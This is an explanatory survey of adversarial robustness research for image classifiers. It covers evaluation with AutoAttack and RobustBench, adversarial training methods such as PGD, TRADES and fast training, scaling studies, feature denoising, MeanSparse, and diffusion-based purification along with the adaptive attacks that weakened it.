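Adaptive attacks take skill, and their results are hard to compare because each defence faces a different test. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

1. A version of PGD that maximises the cross-entropy loss and sets its own step size, halving it when progress stalls.
2. The same search with a loss based on the scores, called the difference of logits ratio.
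3. Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.
4. The Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

The second attack is immune to the trick of multiplying the scores by 100. With z₁ and z₃ for the highest and third-highest scores, its loss is

−(z(y) − max over i ≠ y of z(i)) / (z₁ − z₃)

For a cat picture with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and with scores of 200, 100 and 0 it is also −0.5.

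An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because different attacks can succeed on different images. If one attack fools a model on the first half of the test set and another on the second half, the measured robust accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but zero under both. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

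*RobustBench* ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, but it accepts only models that have generally non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules closely match the three ways of breaking gradients that Athalye and colleagues found. They make the scores more trustworthy, but exclude randomised defences and many that first clean the image with a generative model. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious images.

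Even where AutoAttack applies, it gives only an upper bound on a model's accuracy under attack. It has been run on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated, and on two of those four it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. Talluri cites a later attack, by Guo and colleagues, that was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### One norm and one budget

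A single score also doesn't show how a model performs under other norms and budgets. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under the ℓ∞ norm was in the bottom half under the three other norms they tried. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 66.5% at the usual ℓ∞ budget but only 9.1% at an ℓ1 budget of 12.

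Combining different kinds of attack is an even harder test. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark, MultiRobustBench, that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the worst attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

Scionis and colleagues propose using attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. One run then gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest successful perturbations of five images have norms of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.5 and 20% at a budget of 1.

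Their method combines several such attacks, repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack improves the overall estimate most per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model. They chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 queries per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack across the whole range of budgets on all 13 models for the ℓ1 norm, 12 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞.

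At the standard ℓ∞ budget, however, they did so on only 5 of the 13, although AutoAttack needed no more than about 6,700 queries on any of them. The differences there averaged only 0.2 percentage points, so the new method adds most for other norms and budgets. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reliably evaluate defences that mask gradients, because it uses only white-box attacks that follow them.

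### Can software do the testing?

Talluri's AUTO-ART is a software package with more than 50 attacks. Before running the slower ones, it screens a model with a quick robustness estimate and a check for gradient masking. Talluri reports that the estimate takes about a thirtieth of the usual time and has a rank correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack. At that level, the two put roughly nine out of ten pairs of models in the same order. Earlier work had validated the estimate only on convolutional networks, so it may not carry over to other designs.

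The masking check was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. This figure doesn't measure how often the check missed a masked defence, which is a more dangerous error than a false alarm. The results also come from the package's own developer.

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate every defence, because someone has to study each one and find its weakest part. AI agents might eventually do this. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark, measures whether agents based on language models can break defences without help. Talluri reports that one agent broke 75% of the defences written like simple exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 21% of the defences in research code, but only 54% of the exercises. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents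 can do.

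## How well does adversarial training protect a model?

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against its current weights. On CIFAR-10, it has raised robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 from close to 0% to about 75%. Of the defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked, only forms of adversarial training kept their claimed accuracy. But adversarial training takes far more computation than ordinary training, makes models less accurate on unaltered images, and protects them poorly against kinds of change not used in training.

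### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. If the trainer could bring the whole expression close to zero, almost no image would have an adversarial example within the budget. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. One training step works as follows:

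1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, still using the correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Change the weights slightly to lower this loss, then discard the altered images and take the next batch.

The altered images must be new each time because a perturbation that fools the current weights may not fool the next ones.

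Step 4 might not make progress, because the attacker's best perturbation changes along with the weights. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the trainer can hold the worst perturbation fixed and still lower the worst-case loss with a small weight update. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because real networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily in the experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

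*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that a CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate against a 20-step PGD attack. Attacks made without access to its weights were less effective. Its accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples made for a separate adversarially trained copy and 86.0% on those made for an ordinarily trained copy.

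Mądry and colleagues also found that robustness requires a larger network. An ordinary classifier only has to put each training image on the right side of the decision boundary, while a robust one has to do the same for every allowed variation of that image, which takes a more complicated boundary. When they trained very small networks against PGD, these gave every image the same label, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of the same size.

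### Why training on FGSM examples failed

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data, but their search for perturbations was too slow for large experiments. FGSM needs only one gradient per image, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make new examples throughout training. They gave equal weight to the loss on the original image and on its altered version:

½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), y)

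On MNIST, FGSM training reduced a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained instead with one of two kinds of random noise, of the same maximum size, still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, because random changes rarely produce a difficult input. FGSM training also slightly reduced the error rate on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network.

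*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) extended adversarial training to ImageNet and found that it made networks resistant to single-step attacks. Some of the trained networks were more accurate on adversarial examples than on unaltered images. The paper attributed this to label leaking, in which a single-step attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry a recognisable trace of that label.

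Mądry and colleagues observed the same effect, and their FGSM-trained networks had no resistance to PGD at large budgets. FGSM produces one altered version of each image by moving every pixel by the full budget. A network can learn to classify that version correctly and still misclassify images between it and the original. PGD takes smaller steps and finds those errors. At small budgets, the loss is close to linear, so both attacks find similar examples and FGSM training works reasonably well.

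### TRADES: accuracy against stability

The min-max objective uses only altered images, so the trainer cannot directly control clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, a training method that adds this control. Its derivation splits the robust error into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of images that the model misclassifies when they are unaltered. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but would misclassify after some perturbation within the budget. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%.

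The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

L(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the model's probabilities, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) · log(p(c) / q(c)), summed over all classes c

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The weight β sets how much stability counts.

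Suppose one network gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and an attacker can swap these probabilities. The first term is 0.22 and the divergence is 0.83, so with β = 5 the loss is about 4.4. Another network gives "cat" only 0.6, but the attacker can't push this below 0.55. Its first term is higher, at 0.51, but the divergence is about 0.005, so the loss is about 0.54. TRADES therefore favours the less confident, more stable network.

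In practice, a few PGD steps on the divergence find the perturbation, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes. TRADES won the final round of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, and leading models still use it.

A larger β doesn't always make a model more robust. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tried values from 2 to 6 on a vision transformer, a network that compares small patches of an image with one another. As β rose, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β = 3 and fell to 70.7% with β = 6.

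### Cheaper training and its sudden collapse

Every PGD step requires another gradient computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that with the usual 10-step attack, each training step takes nine times as much computation. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proposed a shortcut called "free" adversarial training, which uses the same gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation.

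*Fast is better than free* (2020) returns to single-step training, starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. This can produce reasonably robust networks, but training sometimes fails abruptly, which the paper calls catastrophic overfitting. With FGSM steps larger than 11/255 and a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows such a collapse on CIFAR-10. Around the 13th pass through the training data, accuracy suddenly rose under FGSM and fell under 10 steps of PGD. Anyone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have thought training was going unusually well. FGSM accuracy rose on test images as well as training images, so the network had overfitted to the attack, not to the images.

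A regular check with PGD reveals the collapse, and the trainer can then stop and keep an earlier version of the network. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes checking for overfitting every 20 batches and, if it has begun, training on PGD examples for the next 20 instead of stopping. Collapses then become rare, so the extra PGD training adds little training time.

The cause of the collapse is still under study. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links it to abnormal training examples whose perturbations fail to mislead the network. Training on these examples distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them. Suppressing them can prevent the collapse. Lin also finds that the network comes to rely on shortcuts that only look robust, and disrupts these by perturbing the weights during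 training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the weights.

### More data, larger networks, longer training

Much of the improvement since 2017 has come from scale. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers use diffusion models to generate millions more. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and the length of training the same:

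| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated images raised both accuracies by about 17 percentage points. This fits the theory of Schmidt and colleagues that robust classifiers need more training data than merely accurate ones. The PGD figures are slightly too high, since AutoAttack usually gives a result about one point lower.

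Larger networks and longer training brought smaller gains. Under AutoAttack, the baseline vision transformer reached a robust accuracy of 71.3% after 2,000 passes of 50,000 images each. A larger version reached 72.2% after the same number of passes, and the baseline reached 72.5% after 6,000. The larger version reached 75.0% after 10,000 passes, or 500 million images. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, that run would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

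### How far can scaling go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much further scaling could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, then fitted formulas to the results. For images as good as real ones, the loss is

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments (β is unrelated to the weight in TRADES). The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same. Lower-quality images increase both B and E.

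The formulas showed that the previous leading model was too large for its training data. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It beat the previous model by about one percentage point. With more computation, their best network reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy.

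They also predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, which is about where they put human accuracy. Matching people would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data, or about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The estimate is very rough because it extends the curve to several hundred million times the computation used by their best network, which was a little over 10²¹ operations.

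To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the best network. The team judged 727 of these images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some had become ambiguous, and for 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. If people classified the 7,371 test images that had not fooled the network correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%.

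This is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what a small picture shows, so a perfect score would be the wrong goal. It is weaker evidence for a ceiling at exactly 90%, because the people all belonged to the research team and the images came from attacks on one network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues showing that images made to fool robust networks also fool people more easily, so attacks on better networks might produce more invalid images. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's score only from 73.7% to 79.5%, so most of its errors are on pictures that people can recognise.

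### Scores in 2026

In *VanillaBench*'s July 2026 listing of *RobustBench*, the top models all use MeanSparse, a step that filters a network's internal values after training. The leader for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a WideResNet-94-16. It has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, but its robust accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points higher. The table compares the leaders with Wu and colleagues' vision transformers, which are not among the leaders. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10's but fall into 100 classes.

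| Dataset and budget | *RobustBench* leader, clean / robust | Wu and colleagues, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% / 75.3% | 95.8% / 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% / 87.3% | 97.0% / 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% / 44.8% | 82.5% / 44.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% / 62.1% | not tested |

Wu and colleagues claim a 3.9-point gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they compare their network with an older leading model that scored 71.1%. Compared with the 2024 leader, their network has higher clean accuracy and almost the same robustness. The newest model in *RobustBench* dates from 2024, so the ranking may miss later progress.

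Recent work on training methods mostly uses much smaller networks. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods on PreActResNet-18, a small CIFAR-10 network. A 2020 method reached 50.1% robust accuracy and a 2023 method reached 49.4%, both with clean accuracies of about 81% to 82%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition to adversarial training that raised a small network's accuracy against an ensemble of attacks by 5 points, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Gains at this scale may not carry over to networks already trained on hundreds of millions of images.

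### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in a simple setting no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In one example of this setting, each input has a label of +1 or −1 and contains one coarse number, also +1 or −1, which matches the label 90% of the time. The input also contains 100 faint numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

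A classifier that predicts the label from the sign of the faint numbers' average is right 97.7% of the time. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 can shift every faint number towards the other class, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to 2.3%. The same budget can't change the sign of the coarse number, so a classifier that uses only the coarse number is right 90% of the time, with or without an attack. No classifier can do better under attack, because the attacker can always cancel the information in the faint numbers.

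*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. If the coarse number already points to the wrong class and the attacker reverses the faint ones too, the input looks entirely like the other class. It is then questionable to call the classifier's answer an error, much as with Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images.

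*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". In the standard test sets it examines, images from different classes are far enough apart that one classifier could be accurate and robust on all of them. This shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training on a limited number of images can find it. Adding generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy, so part of the trade-off comes from a shortage of data. But raising β in TRADES still lowered clean accuracy, even with 50 million generated images.

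In practice, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy considerably. *VanillaBench* compares 184 of the 186 adversarially trained models in *RobustBench* with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Average loss, all matches | Average loss, same design only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
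| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

Only 90 of the matches are exact. For the other 94, nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design, so *VanillaBench* uses a related one. For example, it compares robust WideResNet-70-16 models with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8. This matters most for CIFAR-100, where using only exact matches reduces the average accuracy loss by 3.5 points. However, the true loss could be larger than the table suggests, because many robust models trained on generated images and for much longer than the ordinary networks, which might have improved with the same training.

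The gap between robust and ordinary models in accuracy on unaltered images has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the average for robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. But the most robust CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, about 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary model.

### Other norms and other changes

Training against one norm guarantees little about robustness under another. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 includes every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, because no single value can change by more than the ℓ2 norm. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about 16 times as large, and most of the perturbations it allows fall outside the ℓ∞ budget used in training. Conversely, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 includes every ℓ∞ perturbation only up to about 2 brightness levels.

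The networks trained by Mądry and colleagues were at least as accurate at ℓ∞ budgets below the one used in training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just above the training budget of 0.3. The MNIST network also appeared to resist ℓ2 perturbations, but the Square Attack overcame this resistance. Tests by Scionis and colleagues show that newer models can also be far weaker under other norms.

The min-max objective doesn't reward a network for resisting changes outside the perturbation budget, such as the cropped logos that got phishing pages past a commercial detector. Developers could add such changes to the inner maximum, but they would first need to know which ones to expect and have an attack that searches for them.

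In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) instead try to make a model withstand most random perturbations of an image, even if a few still succeed. Their method samples several adversarial examples of each image and gives each a weight proportional to exp(−c · loss), so the most damaging ones count least. With c = 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, while standard adversarial training would weight them equally. Zhang and colleagues report that this consistently improves resistance to random perturbations. That is useful against sensor noise, but an attacker looks for the rare perturbations to which this method gives little weight.

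## What does feature denoising do, and can noise be removed from the input instead?

Feature denoising smooths the values inside a network, where a faint perturbation of the image has grown into strong noise. It adds a few percentage points of robust accuracy to adversarially trained networks. Other defences clean the image before the network receives it. The best-known of these, diffusion purification, at first seemed to beat adversarial training, but better attacks cut its reported robust accuracy by about a third.

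### Faint in the image, strong inside the network

Most image networks compute feature maps at each layer. A feature map is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each location in the image. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, compared the feature maps of ImageNet photographs before and after a PGD attack with a budget of 16 brightness levels. In one example, a ResNet-50 network recognised a digital clock, and one of its feature maps was active mainly around the clock. After the attack, the network classified the image as a space heater, and the same map was also active in irrelevant parts of the image.

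The budget limits changes to pixels but not to features, so the perturbation can grow from layer to layer until false activations outweigh the true ones. The evidence for this is mostly visual. Xie and colleagues found it hard to measure the noise comparably across networks, because changing a network's design or training also changes the size of all its features.

### The denoising block

Their remedy is a block that they insert between the layers of the network. It works as follows:

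1. Smooth the feature maps with a filter.
2. Pass the result through a 1×1 convolution, which computes learned weighted sums of the different feature maps at each location.
3. Add the result to the block's original input.

Smoothing also removes useful detail, so step 3 adds the original features back, and the 1×1 convolution in step 2 learns how to combine the smoothed features with them. Without the convolution, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 45.5% to 36.8%, and without the addition, training failed.

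Xie and colleagues tried four filters. The mean and median filters replace each value with the mean or median of a 3×3 neighbourhood. The bilateral filter takes a weighted mean of the neighbourhood, with weights that depend on how similar the features are. Non-local means does the same over the whole feature map:

yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

Here xᵢ holds the feature values at location i, f is the weight for a pair of locations, and C scales the result. In the most accurate version, the weight is

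f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(θ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ) / √d)

where θ and φ are learned linear transformations, d is the number of feature maps, and C is the sum of the weights.

Suppose a single feature map has four locations with true values 1.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5, and noise changes them to 2, 1, −1 and −2. If θ and φ leave the values as they are, the weights for the second location are proportional to e², e¹, e⁻¹ and e⁻². Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01, so the weighted average, which is the location's new value, is about 1.6. The same calculation for every location gives 1.9, 1.6, −1.6 and −1.9. The difference within each pair shrinks from 1 to about 0.3, and the two pairs stay far apart. A plain average of all four would make every value 0.

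### How much do the blocks add?

Xie and colleagues added four blocks to ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, and trained the whole network adversarially on ImageNet with 30 PGD steps per image. They trained a second ResNet-152 the same way, without the blocks. The attacks in the table could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels. They used full access to the network, including the blocks, to push its prediction towards a randomly chosen wrong label.

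| Network, both with adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, 10 PGD steps | Accuracy, 2,000 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The denoising blocks added 3.2 to 3.4 percentage points of accuracy under attack, but most of the robustness came from adversarial training. Against a 10-step attack, the network without blocks already scored almost 25 points above the previous best result of 27.9%, though it also differed from the earlier network in design. These scores are not comparable with *RobustBench*'s ImageNet scores, where the perturbation budget is about a quarter as large but any wrong label counts as a successful attack.

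The blocks also raised accuracy on clean images by 3.0 points, almost as much as they raised accuracy under attack. When Xie and colleagues trained only on clean images, adding blocks changed clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The blocks may therefore help the network learn from adversarial training images in general, rather than specifically removing perturbations at test time.

All four filters improved accuracy under white-box attack, and non-local means improved it most. Each also beat a block that had the 1×1 convolution but no filter, so the convolution's extra weights don't explain the whole gain.

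The results were different under black-box attack, where only non-local means clearly helped. Xie and colleagues used the five best attacks from a 2017 competition, doubled the perturbation limit to 32 levels, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks. The network without blocks scored 43.1%, and the version with only the 1×1 convolution scored 44.1%. The mean, median and bilateral filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4%. Non-local means reached 46.4% with four blocks and 49.5% with a block after every group of layers.

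A larger network with these blocks won the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses. It classified 50.6% of the images correctly under all 48 submitted attacks, compared with 40.8% for the runner-up and less than 10% for everyone else. The competing attackers couldn't see the network's weights, so the white-box results are better evidence of its robustness.

### MeanSparse: removing small variations

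Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, filter the features of a network after adversarial training is complete. They reason that values near a feature's mean are very common and so carry little information, but that an attacker can still exploit small variations there. Their method runs the training images through the network once to find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature map. It then filters every feature value a before the network's non-linear steps:

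- If |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, replace a with μ.
- Otherwise, leave a unchanged.

The constant α sets the width of the blocked range. With μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and α = 0.2, the filter replaces every value from 0.3 to 0.7 with 0.5. An attacker who moves a feature from 0.5 to 0.65 has no effect on the next layer, while a value of 0.9 passes through unchanged.

Under AutoAttack, the filter raised the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network from 73.7% to 75.3%. It added 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on ImageNet, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points in each case. Preparing the filter takes only about an hour and a half on ImageNet and under two minutes on CIFAR-10.

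Part of the gain could come from gradient masking, because the filter's slope is zero inside the blocked range. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and tested it in two ways on a small CIFAR-10 network. Under the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the filter raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. They also designed an adaptive version of PGD to avoid wasting changes on features the filter would block. Under this attack, the filtered network's accuracy was 53.6%, slightly below its 53.9% under ordinary PGD but above the unfiltered network's 51.6%.

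These tests suggest that at least some of the gain is real. However, the adaptive attack, as described, doesn't treat the filter's slope as 1, which backward pass differentiable approximation would do. A stronger attack might remove more of the gain.

The filter can't replace adversarial training. On an ordinarily trained network, it raised accuracy from 49.1% to as much as 56.4% at a perturbation budget of 1/255, but accuracy at 8/255 was still about 0%.

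### Cleaning the image first

A defence that cleans the input can protect an existing classifier without retraining it. Liao and colleagues won the 2017 competition with a network that learned to remove perturbations from pixels, guided by the classifier's high-level features. When Xie and colleagues required this defence to withstand all five of the best 2017 attacks on each image, its accuracy was 0.04%. Without the two attacks that hurt it most, its accuracy was only 13.4%.

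Purification uses a generative model, which has learned what natural images look like, to replace the input with a similar but more natural image. Early versions varied widely in how well they resisted attack. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, tested several on a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, with an attack budget of 16/255. Accuracy under attack was 0% with a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it. With generative adversarial networks (GANs), another type of generator, accuracy ranged from 10.8% to 75.0%, depending on how the defence found a matching image.

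### Adding noise to remove noise

Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noise into images in many small steps. DiffPure classifies an image as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

With x′ for the altered image and n for noise from a standard bell curve, the first step computes

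√a · x′ + √(1 − a) · n

On CIFAR-10, a is about 0.9, so the added noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, about five times the perturbation budget of 8. This noise masks the perturbation but leaves the main shapes detectable by the diffusion model.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise can never push the distributions of altered and unaltered images further apart, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular image will be classified correctly. Too much noise also erases the object along with the perturbation. When they lengthened the noising process by a third, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 91.0% to 89.0%.

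DiffPure's reported results were better than adversarial training's at the time. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, it reached 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reached 40.9% to 44.4%, depending on the classifier.

DiffPure also seemed to protect against several kinds of change at once, because it doesn't train on any particular attack. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The last column is for an attack that slightly bends the image instead of changing its brightness.

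| Defence | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1 | Bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| DiffPure | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

The main drawback is speed. With the step size Nie and colleagues used, the diffusion model has to run about 100 times per CIFAR-10 image and 150 times per ImageNet image before the classifier can start. They consider this too slow for real-time use.

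### What better gradients revealed

The many steps also make DiffPure hard to test. An attacker who computes the gradient in the usual way must store the intermediate results of every step, which takes more memory than is practical. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recalculates those results by solving a second equation. They averaged the gradient over 20 random runs and tested only 512 images because the attack required so much computation.

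When they removed the randomness from the denoising steps, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. But the drop should have raised doubts, because randomness also makes gradients harder to estimate, so the attack may have worked better without it.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed that the original test was too weak. The adjoint method depends on a numerical solver whose errors can make the gradient inaccurate. In their test, the attacker instead computes gradients through a surrogate for the purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps so that the whole calculation fits in memory. The attacker then tests the resulting images on the real defence.

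The next table compares this approach with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The earlier attack was PGD with adjoint gradients for DiffPure and backward pass differentiable approximation for the other three purifiers. DISCO doesn't use a diffusion model, and its gradients can be computed without a surrogate.

| Purifier | Accuracy, earlier attack | Accuracy, better gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
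| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0% |

AutoAttack overestimated DiffPure's robustness even with the better gradients. DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy against it, almost 17 points more than against PGD with averaging. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD for testing random purifiers. Their attack had much less effect under the ℓ2 norm, where DiffPure kept 79.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.5.

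DiffPure does protect the ordinary classifier behind it, which would otherwise score about 0%. But its 46.8% is only about what Mądry and colleagues achieved with adversarial training in 2017, and far below the current *RobustBench* leader.

Later attacks refined the gradients further. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds a loss that disrupts the intermediate images during denoising, and saves memory by computing the gradient one segment at a time. It reports beating earlier adaptive attacks on diffusion purifiers by a large margin. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computes the exact gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest. *ADBM* (2024) combines several of these ideas in its own attack and finds that adding more noise makes DiffPure more robust but steadily less accurate on unaltered images.

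### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Purification works well if the attacker doesn't know about it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that diffusion purification neutralised AutoAttack perturbations, but the test was not adaptive because the perturbations were made against an unprotected ResNet-50.

A defence can be much weaker against an attacker who knows about it, as *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found for AI agents that read images of web-shop pages. When the images were compressed, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. When noise was added without a diffusion model, the same change in the attacker's knowledge cut accuracy from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, but both drops are far larger than its margin of error.

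Researchers agree less about how robust diffusion purifiers are. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues argue that flawed gradients and single-trial tests still inflate the reported robustness figures. Because purification is random, the model may classify an altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If it fails on 20% of independent runs, an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. Kassis and colleagues report that defences also collapse when they take a majority vote over several runs, which should reduce this risk. Talluri calls the question of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving".

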